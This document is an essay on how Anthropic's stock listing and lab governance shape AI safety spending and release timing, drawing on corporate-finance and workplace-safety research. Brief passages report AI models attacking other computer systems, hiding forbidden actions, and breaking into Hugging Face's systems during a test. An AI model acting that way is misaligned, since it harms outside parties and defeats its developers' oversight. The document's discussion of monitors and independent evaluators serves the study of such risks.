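| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
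| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Class F is a single share. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote, and a co-founder can keep a say in how it is voted after giving away 98% of their own shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Because of this share, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt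 such companies from some requirements for independent directors. The prospectus tells Class A buyers that their votes will generally not affect the outcome.

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the extra votes were meant to help insulate Anthropic's founders from outside shareholders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a separate power to choose most of Anthropic's board, while the founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors. Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

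The Trust cannot give orders about a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they could advise against it or replace directors, and the new board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

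The Trust has also not always used all its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

Who can overrule the Trust matters too. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Mowshowitz finds that under the new arrangement, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not designed for AI safety.

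This change makes it harder for outside shareholders to remove the Trust, but the people who can now remove it also own shares. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price. A $10 fall in the share price costs each of them $2.4 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their personal stake in the price, although the charities receiving the money would also benefit from a higher price.

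OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, instead of founders' votes. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025 and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must put the company's mission before shareholders' profits on safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release. On paper this is a stronger and faster check than Anthropic's Trust, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they were largely supervising themselves. If OpenAI's structure makes a listing difficult, an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

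At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds most of the votes through shares with extra voting power, so he can choose the directors and keep his own job. No trust or foundation can overrule him. Other shareholders therefore have very little power to make xAI speed up or slow down its model releases.

### Who can sue

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

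Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Someone harmed by a model can sue over the injury, but not over the directors' neglect of the mission. While a public benefit corporation is private, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of its shares. At Anthropic's May valuation, that stake would have been worth about $19 billion. Once the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. The listing therefore lowered the threshold to about 24,000 shares at the offering price.

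Such a suit would still be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Under the same duty, one shareholder could complain that Anthropic had neglected safety and another that it had neglected profit. The duty's main effect is probably to protect directors who delay a profitable model for good reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty, but the shares sold above the expected price range, which gives no sign of a large discount.

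| Company | Who can remove directors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust for a majority of seats, and the founders' share for the others | Share buyers over false statements, and holders of $2 million of shares over the public benefit duty |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Holders of 2% over the public benefit duty, and the two attorneys general over the Foundation's obligations |
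| SpaceX | Musk, through his majority of votes | Share buyers over false statements, and large shareholders on the company's behalf |

Lawsuits over false statements are the larger risk for a newly listed lab, because investors who bought shares in the offering don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors. Thousands of small shareholders could therefore join one case.

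The threat of shareholder lawsuits can make a lab more careful. Suppose a lab tells investors that it tests every model thoroughly, skips the tests for one model and then has an accident. If its share price falls, shareholders can claim that the lab misled them. They can also sue the directors on the company's behalf for poor supervision. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, shareholders accused the company's directors of failing to monitor safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case in 2021. But fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to make fewer specific promises about safety.

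SpaceX's shareholders are less able to bring such cases. The company has been incorporated in Texas since 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require 3% ownership before shareholders can sue on its behalf. At SpaceX's listing value, 3% was worth about $51 billion.

### What research on listed companies found

The best-known evidence of short-term thinking comes from a survey of managers. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives and interviewed 20 others. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that sacrificed some value.

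Executives in the survey said what they would do in a hypothetical case, not what they had done. But people seldom exaggerate their own bad management, so the answers are worth taking seriously.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist studied actual investment in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015). They matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year, compared with about 4% for the listed ones. Private companies also responded several times more strongly to better investment opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices reacted most to earnings news, as one would expect if shareholder pressure were the cause.

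Companies choose whether to list, so listed and unlisted companies may differ in ways that matching misses. Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) dealt with this problem better, comparing nearly 1,500 companies that completed a listing with more than 300 that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the market falls soon after they file, which has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from the effect of being a better company.

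Listed companies kept producing about as many patents, but later patents cited theirs roughly 40% less than if the companies had stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Acharya and Xu, in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), found that in industries that need a lot of outside money, listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than similar private companies. They found no such advantage where companies could pay for research from their own profits. Feldman and colleagues (2021) used American tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than private ones, mainly because they did more research.

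### How well the findings fit a lab its founders control

Most companies in these studies were much smaller than Anthropic, and most gave every share one vote. Their managers could lose their jobs if the share price fell. The founders of Anthropic and SpaceX have much less reason to fear that, so the results about investment probably overstate the pressure on them.

The type of target also matters. Graham and his colleagues asked about earnings, but investors in Anthropic mainly watch growth, which depends on new models. Pressure for growth is more likely to make a lab spend heavily on new models and rush them to customers. These studies measure total research spending, so they would not detect that kind of short-termism.

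Acharya and Xu's result fits the labs better than the average gap that Asker and his colleagues found, because frontier AI depends on outside money more than almost any other industry. Bernstein's finding about staff also applies, and voting control doesn't stop people from leaving. An Anthropic researcher with millions of dollars of shares can leave no matter who holds the Class F share.

Mark Zuckerberg's majority of Meta's votes let him protect the project he cared about most, but shareholders' anger still affected the rest of the company. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. He kept investing in virtual reality, and that division's operating loss rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. But he also cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and promised investors greater efficiency. Whether similar control would protect safety work at a lab depends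 largely on whether the founders would give it the same priority.

Control also protects founders who make bad decisions. Masulis, Wang and Xie, in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), found that as insiders' share of the votes rose above their share of the profits, companies made worse acquisitions and paid their chief executives more. However, Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with a single class fell slightly behind. This doesn't show that the extra votes caused the better returns, because investors may accept weak voting rights only from the most promising companies.

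### What a listing gives a lab

Listing also reduces some pressures. Anthropic nearly doubled its cash through the listing and the sale to its partners, and it never has to repay that money. A lab with that much money can afford to delay a model for three months, while a private lab about to run out of cash may have to release its model to attract the next investor.

Private investors usually negotiate rights that public shareholders lack, and a lab that raises money every few months has to convince them each time. Before the listing, Anthropic's preferred shareholders could elect a director to its board, but its public shareholders cannot elect anyone the founders oppose. Anthropic may therefore face less direct control from investors as a listed company than it did as a private one.

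Disclosure is the other benefit. Almost everything outsiders know about Anthropic's commitments became public because of the listing, whereas OpenAI can still choose which figures to release. Anthropic must now report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But these disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so they require a lab to publish its safety spending or test results only if investors would consider them important.

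More frequent disclosure may also bring more pressure. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied American companies that had to report more often between 1950 and 1970. Their yearly investment fell by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets compared with companies whose reporting frequency did not change.

In September 2025 President Trump called for listed companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the agency would propose a change. The SEC has to consult the public and vote on a final rule before companies can stop filing quarterly reports.

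Britain's experience suggests that ending mandatory quarterly reporting would have little effect. Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found that neither change noticeably affected companies' investment, and that fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. Frontier labs might feel even less relief, since Anthropic was announcing its run rate long before any rule required it to publish results.

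## How to judge the effect on safety investment

Anthropic probably spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Accounting rules don't require the company to disclose how much of that it spent on safety, and no frontier lab seems to publish such a figure. People who argue that financial pressure is reducing safety work therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as resignations and reports of refused requests for chips.

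### What to measure

Safety work at a lab includes research on making models behave as their developers intend, testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring for misuse after release. It takes people, compute and time before a launch, and it achieves little unless someone can stop a project when the results are bad.

| Measure | What labs publish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Occasional team sizes | A regular count, with a definition of safety work |
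| Compute | Almost nothing | Safety's share of all the chips a lab uses |
| Testing time | Results of many tests | How long testers had, and at what stage of development |
| Authority to stop | Written rules and a few decisions to pause | How often anyone has used the authority, and at what cost |

Compute would be the most useful figure and is the hardest to get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Staff numbers are easier to disclose but also easier to inflate. A filter that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files is both a safety measure and a product feature, so a lab could inflate its safety headcount by including the people who built the filter.

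Other industries have the same problem. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) notes that companies generally don't track what they spend on protecting workers. One exception, the drilling company Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its total income.

Long testing just before a release may also be less valuable than it sounds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Evaluators could learn more from two weeks with a half-trained model than from a month with the finished one.

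OpenAI has shown that it can stop work. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company paused AI training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion a year on compute, which is nearly $2 billion every two weeks. If training used half of that compute and the chips sat idle, the pause cost about $1 billion. It cost less if OpenAI used the chips for other work.

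Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, which measure output instead of spending. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match the combined results of the hundreds of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. This is better evidence of useful work than a budget would be, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

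### A $10 billion research budget

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, including $1 billion on safety. The next year, it raises its research budget to $25 billion and its safety spending to $1.5 billion. Its chief executive can truthfully announce that safety spending rose by 50%, and a critic can point out that safety's share of the research budget fell from 10% to 6%.

Whether the dollar amount or the share matters more depends on the type of safety work. A new method for detecting deception costs roughly the same to develop whether the lab has one model or ten, so the extra $500 million is a real gain. A falling share is more worrying for testing, which has to grow with the number of models and the range of things they can do.

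When a lab's compute bill is fixed, budget cuts fall unevenly. Suppose long-term contracts account for $7 billion of the original $10 billion budget. The $1 billion for safety consists of $600 million of that compute and $400 million for salaries and outside testing. The lab then cuts its research budget by 10% because of disappointing sales, spreading the cut evenly across the costs it can still change.

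| $ billion | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Safety salaries and testing | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Other salaries and research costs | 2.60 | 1.73 |
| **Research budget** | **10.00** | **9.00** |

The lab has cut its research budget by 10% and its spending on people and testing by a third. If the safety team keeps its chips, safety still makes up 9.6% of the budget, so anyone looking only at that share would miss the cut to people and testing. If managers also moved half of the team's chips to other research, the share would fall to 6.3%.

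### How financial pressure works in both directions

Once a lab has signed a fixed contract, it pays for the chips however it uses them, so giving chips to safety work means giving up whatever else the lab could have done with them. It gives up more when chips are scarce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers, if the press figure of $2.4 billion for that compute is right. At that rate, a lab that was turning customers away would lose as much as $680 million of sales by moving $100 million of compute to safety. Those sales are harder to give up when the lab owes its suppliers more.

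When demand is weak and the lab can't easily rent its idle chips to someone else, the same contract makes safety compute cheap, because the lab has to pay for the chips anyway. A safety team could then have plenty of chips but too few people, as in the budget example.

Revenue can also pay for safety work directly. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if the agent sometimes ignores instructions, so a lab can earn back what it spends on reliability. Fear of lawsuits gives the lab another reason to prevent harm, particularly harm that a court can trace to its model.

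Customers and courts mostly deal with failures that have already happened or could happen soon. Few customers would pay extra for research into whether a model three generations away might deceive its developers. Commercial pressure could therefore increase a lab's total safety spending while moving money away from research on long-term risks.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 it had disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

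Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team got far less in OpenAI's quarterly allocations, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between allocations. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

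The promise was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. Under the 5% version, the team's share would have shrunk quickly as OpenAI's total compute grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its total annually, 5 units a year would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to less than 0.2% in the fourth.

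Financial pressure probably explains only part of what happened. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. That fits a lab with more demand for its chips than it could meet. But five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned days later. The team had lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

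OpenAI also had no stock market listing under way at the time, and it signed most of its largest compute contracts later. The episode is good evidence that a lab can break a safety promise when chips are scarce, but weak evidence about what public shareholders would do.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. A lab with that policy could cut its long-term research without cutting total safety spending, and OpenAI published no figures showing whether it did.

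Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Some of them, including Jan Leike, joined Anthropic, so the field lost fewer of these people than OpenAI did.

The 1% to 2% estimate still seems to be the most recent public figure for the share of compute that any lab uses for safety. It covers only one team at OpenAI and excludes the company's other safety work. Newer resignations have not provided a company-wide figure either. According to The State of AI, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril". The letter gives some sense of his fears but doesn't mention his team's budget.

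### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it does not always try to maximise profit, according to Mowshowitz. A shareholder who later objects to an expensive safety decision will find it harder to claim that the company hid this possibility.

The statement permits Anthropic to spend money on safety but does not commit it to any amount. Other parts of the prospectus point towards commercial priorities. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also finds that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

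That condition is understandable, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers without making the industry safer. But the condition also means investors can't count on Anthropic to put its mission ahead of competition. The best evidence that Anthropic does this would be a decision that clearly cost the company money, with an estimate of how much.

On 2 November, Anthropic changed its prospectus to give investors a more specific warning, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI having dramatically sped up progress, Rijo reports. The threshold comes from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing it could trigger additional safety rules, but investors did not learn what the extra safety work would cost.

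### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic. He wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety commitments and to examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

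The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

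The first report from this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

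Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such secrets, and arguably a safety reason too, since publishing them could speed up the race between labs. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see, though METR did list the types of evidence it could not discuss. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

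Before the work began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI labs and that it shares a building with some lab employees. Anthropic's test of independence covers shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, which are easier to check than friendships. The objection about authority is the strongest, because six well-informed people can reveal a problem but can't order the company to fix it.

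OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a process for settling disputes. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo people will spend four months (two person-years in total) examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests reliably detect behaviour such as deception.

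In September, Sam Altman promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Both judgements seem fair, and a longer second phase would show whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step.

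These programmes probably cost the labs little money, so they are weak evidence of greater safety investment. They could still make that investment measurable. Anthropic already shows METR information it considers too sensitive to publish, and a single figure for the share of compute used for safety would help rivals little. An evaluator inside OpenAI in 2023 could have checked the 20% promise if OpenAI had first defined it.

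### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. For years, Anthropic's team mainly tried to explain that process completely. On 3 December, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

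The team's reasons are mostly technical. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text have improved enough for Anthropic to build monitors with them. Developers have usually looked for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so this check is becoming less reliable. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cases where its models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

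The timing doesn't support financial pressure very well as the explanation for the preference for quick results, even though such pressure would be expected to produce one. Lindsey says the priorities shifted over the past year, so much of the change came before the listing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made by December 2025, although Google DeepMind had no listing ahead of it.

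The technical explanation therefore looks more likely, though both labs compete in the same market and could be responding to the same commercial pressure. A change in direction also isn't necessarily a cut, since Anthropic could be giving the team more people and chips than before. But long-term questions could get less attention if every lab leaves them to others.

### Evidence from other industries

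Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries at American companies from 2002 to 2011. They compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that barely reach a target are more likely to have strained to reach it. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others.

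The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily reduce, such as training. However, companies that just reach their targets may differ from others in ways the comparison does not account for, so the result does not prove that the targets caused the injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury records from 2002 to 2009 to study how workplace injuries relate to a company's debt and cash. They compared each workplace with itself over time to remove the effect of permanent differences such as heavy machinery. Injuries rose in the year after a company's debt increased. The link between cash and injuries disappeared in this comparison, so they also studied a tax break in 2004, the financial crisis and large swings in oil prices. Each event gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In all three cases, the results broadly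 supported the view that more cash leads to fewer injuries, especially at companies with a lot of debt.

Debt can affect customers as well as workers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. They used two events that reduced cash flow across an industry and also compared companies by how much debt fell due when the financial crisis began.

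Mining provides the closest parallel to a lab that is short of chips. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, start from a simple model:

**Profit = price × output − cost per accident × accidents − cost of safety equipment**

When the price of a metal rises, a mine that produces it has more money for safety equipment. But the mine also loses more revenue for each hour spent on safety training, and faster production causes more accidents. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so researchers matched three decades of world prices for 16 metals with injury records from American mines.

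Researchers could also separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of having a reason to speed up production. When the price of a metal from another of its owner's mines rose, a mine could receive more cash without having a new reason to produce faster.

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caskey and Ozel | Company meets or just beats profit forecasts | Injury rate about 12% higher |
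| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt relative to assets rises by one standard deviation | Injury rate 5.6% higher the next year |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Cash flow rises by one standard deviation | Injury rate 8.4% to 11.9% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | Price of the mine's own metal rises by 1% | Injury rate 0.15% higher, safety violations 0.13% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | Price of a metal from the owner's other mines rises | Injury rate falls |

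A standard deviation measures the typical spread between companies. A change of that size has modest effects, but they add up across a large workforce.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more influence. Stock market scrutiny may improve safety, since *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. But Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies. They suggest that private owners put less emphasis on short-term results, which would support Altman's preference for doing safety work in a private company. Private equity buyouts also usually add debt, so debt does not always make a company less safe.

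### What carries over to AI labs

Factories and AI labs have similar reasons to neglect safety. Training workers and testing models both cost money now, while any benefit comes later, and serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a cut was a mistake. The link between spending and outcomes is even harder to see at a lab, because nobody has a count of near-disasters with AI equivalent to factories' injury records.

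Anthropic's fixed compute payments resemble debt, but the findings about companies short of cash don't fit it well in late 2026, because after its listing it had about three and a half times the money it needed for compute payments in the year to September 2027. Anthropic looks more like a mine during a price boom, because it has plenty of money but bears a high cost for every chip that doesn't serve a customer. A cash shortage is a more realistic danger at OpenAI, given its operating losses.

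The effect of debt on safety also depends on the law. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compared China with the United States and found that heavily indebted companies had fewer product failures where lenders could not easily enforce their claims. Fixed payments should therefore reduce safety investment less at a lab that can renegotiate with its suppliers.

The percentages in these studies do not apply to AI labs because they describe injuries to workers, who can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs or refuse to do them. A badly controlled AI model could harm people who never dealt with the lab, and the lab has less financial reason to protect them unless courts or governments make it pay. However, AI safety researchers can easily find other jobs, which gives them more bargaining power than most factory workers.

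In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel also report that the link between pressure to meet forecasts and injuries is weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. Labs have few unions, but lawmakers could increase their liability, and government customers could require a minimum standard of testing before they buy a model.

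## How to judge the effect on release timing

OpenAI cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, shortly before the planned launch, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Anthropic dated the safety report for one of its newest models 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These dates could be read as signs of financial pressure or of caution. To choose between these readings, a reader needs to know what a delay would have cost the lab and what the lab would probably have done if delay had cost nothing.

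### How money can move a launch date

Rivals put the most direct pressure on launch dates. Mowshowitz partly links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to users' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If labs set launch dates out of fear of losing customers, launches should cluster together, and testing should get shorter after a competitor's release.

A lab is under more pressure to release a model on time if it has reserved chips for the launch and must pay for them even if they sit idle. This probably mattered little in 2026, because labs were short of chips and could use any spare ones to serve customers of their existing models.

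A listing affects release timing most in the weeks before the company sets its share price, when a strong new model could persuade investors to pay more. Quarterly targets matter less than they would at an ordinary software company, which can sign a large licence on the last day of the quarter. A lab that charges by usage gets three months of sales that quarter from a model it launches on 1 July, but only ten days' worth from one it launches on 21 September, so it loses few of that quarter's sales if a late-September launch slips.

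### What a month's delay costs, and who pays

Suppose a lab sells $5.7 billion of AI services a month, Anthropic's average in the third quarter. A new model would raise sales by 15%, or about $850 million a month, and the lab would keep $600 million of that after paying for compute and the cloud companies' share. If the lab delayed the launch by a month for extra tests, it would forgo that $600 million and lose another $200 million in future profit from customers who switched permanently to a rival.

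The tests would reduce the chance of a serious failure, such as a model helping criminals shut down hospital computers, from 2% to 1%. Such a failure would cost the lab $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and cost everyone else $150 billion. All these figures except the monthly sales are invented.

| Average effect of waiting a month, $ million | On the lab | On everyone else |
|---|---|---|
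| Profit from the new model's extra sales | −600 | 0 |
| Customers who move to a rival for good | −200 | +200 |
| Customers go without the better model | 0 | −400 |
| Lower chance of a serious failure | +200 | +1,500 |
| **Total** | **−600** | **+1,300** |

The lab would lose a net $600 million by waiting, although the world as a whole would gain $700 million. Even if the tests removed the entire 2% risk, the lab would save only $400 million on average, half of what the delay costs it. For the world as a whole, waiting is worthwhile if the tests reduce the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. If the lab had already paid for the chips to run the new model and had no other use for them, the delay would cost it roughly another $130 million.

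If the lab had to pay for half of other people's losses, it would reverse its decision, because the tests would then save it $950 million on average. But a lab can't pay more than it has, and Anthropic had about $249 billion after its listing, far too little to cover a disaster that cost $2 trillion. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

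A model can also harm outsiders before its launch. MacRumors (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Postponing the unreleased model's launch would not have prevented this, so a lab that delays a release but keeps using the model internally removes only part of the risk.

### Questions to ask about a release

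Nobody outside a lab can fill in the table above with real numbers, least of all the chance of failure, so it is more practical to ask five questions. The first is about the lab's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs.

| Question | What would suggest that money moved the date |
|---|---|
| What did the safety framework require? | The lab weakened or skipped a rule shortly before the launch |
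| What did the tests find? | Bad results, or tests that the lab cut short |
| What was on the commercial calendar? | A share sale or a rival's launch close by |
| Who decided? | Someone who gained from the launch overruled the testers |
| What would have happened without the pressure? | A later launch, judging by the lab's usual habits |

A release date close to a commercial event is, by itself, weak evidence that the event affected the timing. Frontier labs release models so often that nearly every launch falls close to a funding round, a rival's release or the end of a quarter.

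### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI has faced well-sourced accusations of rushing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some had less than a week for o3. A person who tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true, but automated tests don't help much with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

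Three months later, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download. Sam Altman wrote that it needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The weights are the numbers that make up a model. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. The model was going to be free, so the delay cost OpenAI little in direct sales.

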